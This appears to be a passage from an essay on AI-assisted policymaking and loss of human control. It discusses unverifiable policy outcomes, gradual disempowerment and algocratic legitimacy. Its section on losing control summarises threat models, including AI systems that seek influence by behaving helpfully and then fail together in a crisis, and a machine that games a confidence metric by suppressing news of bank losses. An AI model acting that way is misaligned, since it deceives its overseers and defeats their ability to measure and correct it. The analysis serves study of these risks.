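Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever sees the coin. Judging a policy often poses the same problem. Suppose the minister closes the banks on Thursday and no run follows. The closure may have prevented a run, or the depositors might have stayed calm anyway, and she will never see what would have happened if the banks had stayed open. A debate could still expose a false claim about a bank's accounts, but the judge would have to decide what would plausibly have happened without the closure.

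Sending different messages to different towns can sometimes provide the missing comparison. This works less well if panic spreads between the towns, and it doesn't help with a decision that affects the whole country at once.

Many results also come too late. Suppose a machine recommends one change to schools each year, and each change takes 20 years to show its effects. After 30 years, people could judge only ten recommendations, and the machine's owners would probably have replaced it several times. Even an excellent record of predicting next week's bank withdrawals would be weak evidence about its advice on schools.

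The data may also be unreliable. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, argues that learning from past data usually works badly when a society is about to change fundamentally, which is when prediction matters most. He also mentions Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. Its predictions were poor, partly because advertisements influenced those searches and the search algorithms kept changing.

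A machine that talked to everyone could affect its own measurements far more. If the minister rewarded it for raising depositors' confidence, it could make the banks safer or stop people hearing about the banks' losses. A survey might show the same rise in confidence in both cases.

### How people could lose control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano writes that an AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. He argues that AI will make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and that the measures will gradually stop matching what people care about. For example, reported crime might fall because the police suppress complaints.

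People already deal with misleading statistics by finding better ones, and Christiano expects this to work for a while. But he thinks the task will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because many of them really will be getting richer.

Christiano also described a more sudden danger. Some AI systems might come to seek influence, behave helpfully while that served them, and then all fail together during a crisis. He thought such systems could plausibly arise by default, but did not know how common they would be.

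Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of national income, and consumer spending for about 70%. A government funded by taxes from AI companies rather than workers would have less reason to look after workers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep control by supervising the AI systems closely, because the systems' work would be too fast, large and complex. Companies that insisted on close supervision would also lose business to those that didn't.

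This argument applies even if people can understand every report an AI writes, since they could still lose influence if nobody needed their work. If they couldn't understand the reports, they would also find it harder to object, and ordinary people would be more likely to be shut out of important decisions, as Hibbard warns. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give governments more time to respond.

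In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher sees a problem with government by algorithm even if the machine's decisions turn out well, because he thinks a government's right to make binding decisions depends on how it makes them as well as on the results. He separates the complaint that officials collect and use people's data secretly from the complaint that nobody can understand the grounds for the decisions, which openness alone would not solve. If a machine is better than people at finding good policies, there is a strong argument for giving it authority, but citizens might then have little chance to understand or take part in decisions they have to obey.

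Requiring an official to approve every decision may not help, because she may not understand the system well enough to disagree with it. Danaher sees no easy solution, because a society would give up better results by rejecting such systems but would struggle to keep people meaningfully involved if it accepted them.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that decisions nobody can understand become illegitimate when they lead to violations of the public's rights, not simply because nobody can understand them. For instance, a man who loses his disability benefit can't appeal properly if nobody can tell him why. On this view, it matters much less whether anyone can explain the timing of a traffic light.

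### Trust, explanations and shared decisions

People already rely on institutions whose reasoning they can't follow. Few passengers could check the design of an aircraft, and few savers understand a central bank's models. People depend instead on past performance, independent inspectors and courts, and somebody inside the organisation can usually answer questions. A bank could reasonably trust a machine that predicted daily withdrawals better than its staff did, because the bank could check each prediction against the actual withdrawals that evening.

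Past performance is a poorer guide to rare disasters. Suppose a machine has made 1,000 decisions without a disaster. If the decisions were independent and equally risky, the disaster rate could still be as high as about one in 330, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate is far too high for decisions that could bring down the whole banking system.

A society can also forbid officials to act on a recommendation that comes without an explanation people can use. How much harm this does depends on the decision. For the large bank described earlier, using the shorter rule did little harm in calm conditions but a great deal when depositors strongly influenced one another. Competition may increase the harm. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. This is a serious problem for armies and trading firms, but less so for courts, because they don't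 compete with foreign courts for criminal trials.

Such a rule would also need a way to catch false explanations. An official could change one fact in a case, use the explanation to predict the machine's new recommendation, and run the machine to check her prediction. If her predictions kept failing, she would have good grounds to reject the explanation. This is close to Hills's test of understanding, and she could do it without reading any of the machine's reasoning.

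Helbing prefers "distributed collective intelligence" to one machine overseeing everyone, or to a few extremely powerful systems that people may be unable to control. In his view, digital technology can help leaders impose decisions through coercion or manipulation, or it can help people make and coordinate their own decisions, which he considers both freer and more efficient. Hayek's argument about local knowledge supports his view.

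Sharing out decisions would prevent a server like Omniscience from steering everybody, but it would not ensure that anyone understood the combined result. No central machine caused the flash crash of 2010. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't need one either, because thousands of companies and governments could each have a good reason to hand a little more of their work to AI.
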